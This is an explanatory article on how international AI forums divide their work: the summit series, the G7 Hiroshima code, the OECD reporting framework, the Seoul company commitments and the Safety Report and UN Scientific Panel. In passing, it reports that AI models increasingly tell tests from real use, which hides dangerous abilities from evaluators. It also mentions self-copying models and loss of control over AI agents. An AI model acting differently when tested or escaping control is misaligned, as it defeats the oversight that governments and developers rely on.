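# The AI Safety Summits and the other international forums on AI: who does what

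## Which international forums deal with AI, and where do the summits fit?

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK ran the second in Seoul in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Each host chooses the name, the guests and most of the agenda, so the focus has changed over time. According to Digital Watch's *AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), Bletchley focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), Seoul on innovation and security, Paris on economic and social questions, and New Delhi on development and inclusion. The summits produce declarations and voluntary promises. They have no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent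 secretariat.

Governments already had other places to discuss AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies and coordinates economic policy, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies drew on them for its own principles the same year. France and Canada then started the Global Partnership on AI, a grouping of governments and experts. In May 2023 the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, opened the Hiroshima Process, its work on the most advanced AI systems. The main forums now look like this:

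| Forum | Who belongs | What it produces on AI | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites | Declarations; voluntary promises by companies | No |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | Leaders' statements; the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct for developers | No |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries; China is not a member | AI principles; studies; the questionnaire on which companies report how they apply the Hiroshima code | No |
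| Global Partnership on AI | Governments and experts, joined with the OECD's AI work since July 2024 | Ministerial declarations; applied research | No |
| United Nations | 193 member states | General Assembly resolutions; reports by the 40-member UN Scientific Panel; a world meeting, the UN Global Dialogue | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; other countries can join its AI treaty | The Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes: the states that ratify it |
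| AI institutes and the Institute network | Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU's AI Office, as of January 2025 | Tests of advanced models; research; shared testing methods | No, as a network |

The UN Advisory Body is missing from the table because it was temporary. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General convened 39 experts from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity, for 12 months to analyse AI governance and make recommendations. A newer organisation is still being set up. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai.

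These bodies did not take turns. Their main events often fell within days or weeks of one another:

- **26 October 2023:** The UN Secretary-General convenes the UN Advisory Body.
- **30 October 2023:** G7 leaders issue a statement welcoming the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The Bletchley summit meets.
- **21–22 May 2024:** The Seoul summit meets, shortly after the OECD has updated its AI principles.
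- **July 2024:** The Global Partnership on AI joins the OECD's AI work.
- **September 2024:** The UN Advisory Body delivers its final report, the Framework Convention opens for signature, and the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which contains plans for a UN panel and dialogue on AI.
- **November 2024:** The AI institutes launch their network.
- **10–11 February 2025:** The Paris summit meets.
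- **February 2026:** The UN appoints its Scientific Panel, and the New Delhi summit meets.
- **June and July 2026:** The G7 meets at Évian, the UN Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva, and China hosts its World AI Conference in Shanghai, all within about five weeks.
- **May and June 2027:** The UN Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York, and the next AI summit in Geneva.

### The other forums in the four summit declarations

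The governments at Bletchley did not spell out how the summit's work related to that of other forums. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 countries and the European Union, uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times without giving an example. The signatories resolved to work through such forums and to support a network of scientific research that would complement them, but they gave none of the forums a task.

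The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a statement by the chair alone, names other forums that participants had in mind but left out of the text everyone had to agree on. Digital ministers thought their planned scientific report could complement the work of the UN Advisory Body, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. The UK and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty. Participants also expected the Hiroshima principles and code, then a few days old, to set a baseline for leading developers.

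The Seoul summit produced two main texts with different signatories. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They aimed to cooperate through the UN and its bodies, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. They said they would keep supporting efforts to put the Hiroshima code into practice, but only "noted" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the risk-management promises that companies made at the summit. They also looked forward to the UN Advisory Body's final report.

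Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement the next day. The ministers' statement, included with the other Seoul texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives none of those six forums a role on AI. It mentions the UN only by citing a Security Council resolution alongside the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. But the ministers recognised a "unique role" for the AI institutes, through which they planned to share test data and work on common guidelines for safety testing. A statement annexed to the leaders' declaration set out the ambition to link such bodies in an international network. The summit texts assign work most clearly to these institutes, which are the governments' own agencies.

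The Paris statement has the fullest list. Its text, which CNW (2025), a Canadian newswire, carried for the Canadian prime minister's office, acknowledges:

- the UN General Assembly's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact;
- the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency;
- the African Union's AI strategy;
- the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 (including the Hiroshima Process) and the G20.

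The statement does not mention the AI institutes and their network, then three months old, or the Safety Report, the scientific assessment that grew out of Bletchley. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN dialogue and panel, and to align existing efforts so that they complemented rather than duplicated one another, but did not say who would do the aligning. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that analyses energy markets, which was the closest they came to giving an outside body a task. For follow-up on their commitments, they pointed to four coming events outside the summit series, including UNESCO's ethics forum and China's World AI Conference.

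Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the main text of the third summit, held in Paris. The United States declined to sign, as did the United Kingdom, which had founded the summit series 15 months earlier.

Both joined the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had initially joined, including the US and China, and described the agreement as nonbinding. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined too. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

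The New Delhi text essentially returns to Bletchley's practice of saying little about other forums. The signatories promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" but named no other forum. They did name new voluntary projects attached to the summit, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. It is odd that they left out the Global Partnership on AI, which was meeting in the same place. The OECD (2026) had announced a session of the partnership's ministerial council as part of the summit on 20 February.

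The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which both the US and China agreed to, name no other forum. The Seoul leaders' declaration, which China did not join, and the Paris statement, which the US did not join, name many. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, and the hosts' preferences surely influenced what each text included. But some signatories do not belong to the forums that such a list would name, so leaving it out is an easy concession when a summit includes a wide range of countries.

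### Who belongs to what

The UN Advisory Body tried to measure this overlap in membership. For the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its final report, it took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each UN member state had joined. The seven were:

- the OECD AI principles (2019);
- the G20 AI principles (2019);
- the Council of Europe group that drafted the Framework Convention (2022–2024);
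- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024).

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. Of the remaining 68, 44 had joined only one or two.

The seven countries that joined all seven initiatives are the G7 members. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, no other country could have joined all seven. The choice of sample also affects the count of 118 countries that joined none. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and including the UN texts would have brought in far more countries. The 118 figure measures absence from the smaller groups in which governments were writing principles and declarations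 on AI outside the UN. That absence varied widely by region. Every state in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one of the seven initiatives, while 48 of the 54 states in the African group had joined none.

Two of the seven initiatives were summit texts, so the pattern the Advisory Body criticised in 2024 included the summits. The New Delhi summit changed the summits' part in that pattern. The table compares the Advisory Body's count with the states now on the Indian ministry's list, using the same regional groups.

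| UN regional group | Member states | In at least one of the seven initiatives (2024) | Endorsed New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 24 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 22 | 16 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| All | 193 | 75 | 90 |

At least 25 of the 118 countries that had been in none of the seven earlier initiatives must therefore have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. More states have now endorsed it than had joined at least one of those initiatives. But 103 UN members have not, including 42 of the 54 African states, and endorsing a voluntary text after the event is a weaker form of participation than helping to draft a treaty. The summits also lack a steady membership. Only 18 countries and the EU appear on all four lists of signatories, counting the longer ministers' list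 for Seoul, and the US, the UK and China are not among them.

### The case for a separate summit series

The older forums already had principles, a code and a treaty, so the summits needed a purpose of their own. The most developed argument for one appeared in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, a month before the Paris summit. The paper argued that no other forum concentrated on the most capable AI systems, which it defined as systems that match or exceed the most powerful of the day. In its view, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN dealt with AI in general.

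One of the memo's authors had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, and another, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the Safety Report, so they were not detached observers. Their claim is also somewhat too broad. The G7 had at least written the Hiroshima code, which is addressed to organisations developing advanced AI systems, and the Institute network was working on the safety of such systems, as the memo acknowledges. Still, the summits were the only recurring meeting at which political leaders and the leading companies, including Chinese ones, dealt specifically with these systems.

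To protect that focus, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the series into two tracks. Track 1 would handle the governance and safety of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI capabilities, and a committee of those members would set its agenda. Leading companies would be participants or observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest, with the host choosing the agenda. Countries would bid to host two years ahead, and the role would rotate between regions. A small core staff would stay on from one summit to the next, and the series would have regular contact with the UN and the Institute network.

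The memo acknowledged that singling out advanced AI might create artificial divisions within AI governance as a whole, but argued that these systems posed distinctive enough problems to justify their own track. This argument justifies the track's narrow subject better than its narrow membership. The provisional list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU. It includes all of the G7, China and India, but no country from Africa or Latin America. The memo accepted that a select group would lose some legitimacy and relied on Track 2 to make up for it. Governments that had just read the Advisory Body's figures might well have seen the same pattern in this list.

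Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), who included some of the same authors, updated the memo in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They found that the summits had grown in scale and participation and that hosts were now known through 2028, which partly met the memo's call for advance planning. Otherwise the series still ran on informal arrangements, with host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and they concluded that this limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated the call for two tracks and a more durable secretariat, and suggested technical meetings alongside the summits so that work on advanced AI would not suffer as the public event expanded.

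Nobody has created a secretariat for the AI summits, partly because of how the series began. Velasco and colleagues noted in the original memo that countries usually set up an organisation first, by treaty or agreement, and its staff then convene the summits, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits came before any institution, so governments would now have to negotiate a secretariat's membership, funding and control. Using an existing secretariat would also be difficult. The OECD already serves the Global Partnership on AI, for example, but China is not an OECD member and might not trust it with the job.

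In the meantime, another organisation must run anything a summit starts that needs work between summits. The UK's technology ministry took on the Safety Report from the start, commissioning it and appointing Bengio to lead the writing. The network that leaders proposed in Seoul could rely on institutes that governments were already setting up and paying for, and the International Energy Agency backed the Paris energy observatory. The New Delhi signatories named no body to maintain the Trusted AI Commons or the other platforms in their declaration. Unless the Indian government or some other organisation takes them on, the Swiss hosts will inherit projects that nobody is responsible for running.

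## Why did AI companies make promises both to the G7 and at the summits?

Two groups of governments asked AI companies for promises within months of each other. The G7 wanted a broad code of good practice for developers of advanced AI. The summit hosts asked leading companies, including some Chinese ones, how they would handle the most severe risks. Much of the content overlapped, so a company that had accepted one request had little reason to refuse the other. The requests differed more in their follow-up, since the G7 asked the OECD to collect and publish companies' answers and the summit hosts didn't assign anyone to do this.

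### From the Hiroshima code to a public archive

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was spreading quickly. That October they welcomed 11 guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a longer text that expands the principles into 11 voluntary actions. These range from testing for risks before release to protecting personal data. Both texts build on the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, which set out five general values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments.

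The G7 invited organisations to endorse the code but attached no list of signatories. Some companies supported it publicly. Inflection AI, a US start-up, argued in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code would extend to the rest of the world the promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. A company that sells in many countries has an interest in this because one set of expectations is easier to meet than several.

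The code included no way to check whether anyone followed it. The G7 promised only to propose monitoring tools later, in consultation with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and others. G7 ministers took this up in their Trento Declaration of March 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group then called on the OECD to develop the tools. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the finished version, the Hiroshima reporting framework, at the Paris summit in February 2025.

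The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 open questions in seven sections and no page limit. In April 2025 the OECD published the first reports, from 20 organisations. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found them hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models.

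On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0. The OECD (2026) and its staff's later article, OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, describe these main changes:

- Several questions now combine tick-box answers with free text, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice.
- Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can each concentrate on the questions that fit their role.
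- The questions take account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.
- A simpler form makes reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms.

The update did not introduce any checking. The OECD still publishes each report without reviewing or verifying it.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's archive held 35 reports for the year, up from 25 for 2025. At least 15 of the 2025 participants had reported again. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version, but the archive listed no 2026 report under either name.

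The texts G7 leaders issued at the Évian summit in June 2026, weeks after the update launched, did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The OECD can run the questionnaire without the leaders' support, but companies may feel less pressure to answer it if the leaders who started the process stop mentioning it.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

The summit promises also began with a request. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, officials encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments turned this request into the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had agreed to them by 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025.

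Each signatory promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. The commitments, whose full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover only the most advanced general-purpose systems. A company must state what level of risk it would find intolerable, how it will stay below that level, and what it will do if it cannot.

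*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the companies' commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds. The companies' commitments did not depend on that work, so each company could set its own thresholds.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 deal with different matters. Under the first, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, Fortune reported. The Indian government hoped this would help officials make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing AI systems in more languages and local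 contexts. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* named Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian participants, alongside global companies.

Neither New Delhi promise requires a company to have a safety framework or set a risk threshold, so a company could keep both promises without doing anything it promised in Seoul. The summits therefore have two separate sets of company promises, whereas the G7 has kept one code and revised the questionnaire attached to it.

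### The code and the Seoul commitments compared

The preamble to the Seoul text lists eight current best practices, including protecting unreleased models from theft, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Each has a counterpart in the Hiroshima code, so the list added little for a company already following the code. The new obligations are in the numbered paragraphs after the preamble.

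| Issue | Hiroshima code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | None. Companies should pay attention to listed risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves | Companies set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them |
| Duty to stop | Companies should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks", but the code does not define the term | Companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds |
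| Outside testing | Companies should use independent external testing as well as their own | Companies promise external red-teaming, consider other outside evaluations "as appropriate", and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all |
| Publication | A transparency report for each significant new release, plus risk management policies | A safety framework by the Paris summit, then public information on how the company applies it, with exceptions for security and trade secrets |
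| Who checks | Nobody at first. Since 2025 companies can report through the OECD, which does not verify their answers | Nobody. Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing whether they keep to their frameworks |

The thresholds are the most important difference, because a promise to stop means little unless people can tell when it applies. Under the Hiroshima code, a company and its critics could argue indefinitely over whether a risk was "substantial". A company that signed the Seoul commitments has to define in advance how much risk is too much, but it can choose a lenient threshold that makes the promise easy to keep.

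The Hiroshima code is stronger than the Seoul commitments on routine disclosure. It calls for a report on every significant release, with details of the safety tests and their results. A Seoul signatory could publish its framework once and say much less about each later model.

### Two companies: Anthropic and Zhipu AI

Anthropic has documents under both the summit commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process. It adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, so when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 it already had the kind of document they required. In April 2025 it was among the first to file a Hiroshima report. Its report was ten pages long, one of the shortest in the list compiled by Bogen and colleagues. Google's was 28 pages and Microsoft's was 60. Anthropic was not on the OECD's published list of organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, but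 it reported again in 2026.

The two documents serve different purposes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked the safeguards on a model to what the model could do, which is the main subject of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that the policy specified no measures for identifying new areas of risk before release. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) noted, however, that Anthropic did have red-teaming and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The Hiroshima code specifically encourages bug bounty programmes, so it makes sense for a company to describe them in its Hiroshima report. Neither the OECD nor a summit host checks whether a company's two documents agree.

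Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was one of the first 16 Seoul signatories. As of November 2025, nine months after the deadline, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhipu has not filed a Hiroshima report either. Under the original rules, the OECD accepted reports only from organisations in its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI, or places that had adopted its AI Principles. China was in none of these groups, so Zhipu could not have taken part.

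Most Seoul signatories are missing from the Hiroshima archive, including many from eligible countries, such as the American companies Meta, IBM and xAI. Of the first 16 signatories, only Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI clearly appear in it.

### What the OECD added

The OECD gave the G7 permanent staff, working definitions and a public archive, all of which the summits lacked. Its staff designed and tested the questionnaire, then revised it after the first year. They also study the answers. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) examined the first 20 reports for the OECD, and another analysis will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

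The archive lists all the reports by organisation and publication date, so a reader can compare an organisation's answers from year to year. To check the Seoul promises, a reader must search for each company's framework separately. The Future of Life Institute reported that it could find no framework for several companies.

According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system covers machine-based systems that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That is close to a definition of AI in general, and much wider than the Seoul definition. This helps explain why the archive includes reports from a South Korean preparatory school and, since 2026, the Paris transport operator RATP. These reports may help similar organisations, but they contain little information about the most capable models.

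The Global Partnership on AI gave the OECD a wider group of governments to work with. The partnership had been a separate body since 2020, although the OECD had always hosted its secretariat. In July 2024, the two combined their work on AI under the partnership's name. The Hiroshima code had listed them as two separate bodies to consult on monitoring, but after the merger one secretariat served both.

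The OECD reported that the partnership's ministers and delegates have since named wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework as one of their priorities. The partnership's membership also widens the pool of companies that can report. India, for example, belongs to the partnership but not to the OECD, and the Indian company Infosys reported in both 2025 and 2026. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), Infosys also helped the OECD and Japan's communications ministry host a session on the G7 framework at the New Delhi summit, so the framework has now appeared at two summits in a row.

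### Did the promises change what companies did?

The best evidence that the promises had an effect comes from the Seoul deadline. Three companies had safety frameworks before the summit, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by November 2025, so at most nine frameworks can be a result of the Seoul promise. Some of those nine companies may have acted for other reasons, such as upcoming laws, but a public promise with a deadline probably helped.

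The content of the frameworks is weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar unevenness in how well companies kept their earlier promises to the White House. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, and the other ten scored 41%. The forum's technical advice may help its members keep such promises. Companies already working on safety may also have been more likely to join.

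There is less evidence that the Hiroshima code changed anything. Bogen and colleagues, drawing on 110 survey responses and interviews, found that preparing a report had some internal value for companies. Large ones could use it to coordinate work different teams were already doing. The reports can also reveal gaps. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 organisations that build or use AI agents had specific ways to identify the risks, but only eight described assessing the tools, data and other systems connected to an agent as well as the model. These are companies' own accounts, with no earlier figures for comparison, so they cannot show that the code caused any of the practices.

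The law may have had more influence. Hersey (2025) observed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that many of the first reports emphasised EU legislation as a guide to company practice. The French AI safety centre CeSIA later compared version 2.0 with the EU's rules and found that 80% of the questions concerned requirements that those rules also covered, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. A company can therefore reuse much of its legal paperwork in a Hiroshima report. This makes reporting less work, but it also means that a good report may mostly reflect what the law already required.

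Voluntary disclosure also lets companies choose which risks they discuss. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers that are not publicly traded, and the researchers collected most of their data before version 2.0 appeared. They recommended that reporting frameworks include questions about which risks companies face and what they are doing about each one.

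### Is it worth having both?

The argument against having both is that companies write two documents about much the same practices, and readers have to find and compare them. A company can also point to whichever document makes it look better. The OECD reduces this risk to some extent by stating that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework, but few customers or journalists are likely to read the disclaimer.

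Even so, the two sets of promises serve different purposes. The Hiroshima code covers a wide range of harms, and companies now publish reports under it that can be compared from year to year. The Seoul commitments apply to the few companies whose models could cause the most severe harm, and only they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds. Their signatories also include Chinese developers, whom the OECD's rules have kept out of the Hiroshima reports.

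The duplication in record-keeping is harder to defend. The OECD says version 2.0 already takes account of other voluntary commitments, so the OECD could ask Seoul signatories to link to their safety frameworks, state their thresholds and report any changes. This would give the Seoul promises the public record they lack, with little extra work. But to include Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories, the OECD would have to open its archive to companies from countries it doesn't usually include.

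## Why are there two scientific reports and two world meetings on AI?

To judge what AI companies promise and disclose, governments need independent evidence about what AI systems can do and how they can go wrong. They now get it from the Safety Report and the UN's Scientific Panel. The UK started the Safety Report through the summits because it wanted a regular account of the risks of advanced AI. The UN later created its panel, with a wider subject and members from every region, because most countries had little part in the smaller forums. Each report has its own meeting. The Safety Report has come out before every summit since Seoul, and the UN panel presents its findings at the UN Global Dialogue.

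### A summit report without a permanent home

The other governments at Bletchley Park supported the Safety Report, but the UK set the procedures alone and gave the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

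Governments influence the text through an advisory panel whose members they nominate. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. These advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. Ireland's representative, for example, thought the interim version "excessively negative" in tone and recorded a brief dissent.

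The United States is not on the 2026 list, although a year earlier the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* had named it among the countries that put experts forward. Bengio said that US officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The reason is unclear. American researchers still helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The report therefore lost little expertise, but it lost the official backing of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

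In January 2025 the UK promised to run the report's secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Nearly two years later, nobody appears to have announced one. The staff for the 2026 edition came from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and the British government owns the copyright. The report therefore still depends heavily on one government's interest in it.

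Finding a new host is difficult because every candidate has a serious weakness. Pouget and colleagues considered three in 2024:

- **The Institute network** would know the technology well, but it had few members and China was not one of them.
- **The OECD** has long experience of yearly technical reports, but its 38 members work by consensus and do not include China.
- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations, is more independent and more inclusive, but it often has to raise money project by project.

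### How the UN got its own panel

In its final report of September 2024, the UN Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train people in AI, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office inside the UN. Governments adopted the first two that month in the Global Digital Compact, then spent almost a year on the details. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, creating the panel and the UN Global Dialogue.

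The hardest question was how much control governments should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final arrangement, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts, the General Assembly appoints them for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity.

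The consensus broke down on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

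Other governments answered from different directions:

- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance.
- Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries dependent on one another in ways that no state can govern alone.
- China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions, as a core issue.
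- The UK supported the panel but urged its members to agree how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.
- Ukraine also supported the panel. It abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the expert nominated by Russia.

The American objection doesn't fit the panel's powers very well, since the panel can only summarise existing research and the resolution excludes military AI from its work. The objection makes more sense as a warning about what might come later, because shared evidence and a yearly meeting are a natural starting point for rules. Despite the objection, two of the panel's 40 members are American, and a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue five months after the vote.

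### What the two reports cover

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. At a UN briefing that day, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members had written it in about a month and a half. A full report is due in 2027.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
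| Mandate | The UK commissioned the series at the Bletchley summit; it has no permanent host | A General Assembly resolution requires a yearly report and allows shorter briefs |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | Bengio leads more than 30 writers; governments nominate advisers | 40 members from 37 countries, whom the General Assembly appoints |
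| Staff | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila | UN officials, with drafting help from the UN University |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Main findings | Capabilities are improving unevenly, safety tests are becoming less reliable, and developers need several layers of safeguards | Capabilities are outpacing oversight, a few countries and companies control AI development, and its benefits are spreading unequally |

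The difference in scope is partly deliberate. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to complement the UN panel's work, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers human rights, the environment, education, agriculture and children's safety, among other subjects.

The two reports are therefore useful to different readers. An official who must decide how far to trust a company's safety tests will learn more from the Safety Report. It explains that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. It also covers safeguards in detail and includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030.

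A health ministry choosing a translation system would find the UN report more useful. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also estimated that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence on how well they work.

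The two reports still overlap a lot. Both discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and the loss of human control over AI. Both also describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The UN panel cites the Safety Report as a source, and besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) introduces the panel's September 2026 brief on losing control of AI agents, a subject central to the Safety Report.

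Neither report recommends what governments should do. At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. In his view, scientists should establish the facts, and governments should decide what they want separately, at the Dialogue. He cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line, as an example of what happens when the two mix.

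### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either companies or governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made several criticisms:

- The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but not the amounts or conditions.
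- It published no declarations of members' interests.
- It did not explain how members chose topics or settled disagreements.
- It warned that developers often assess their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about AI's abilities.

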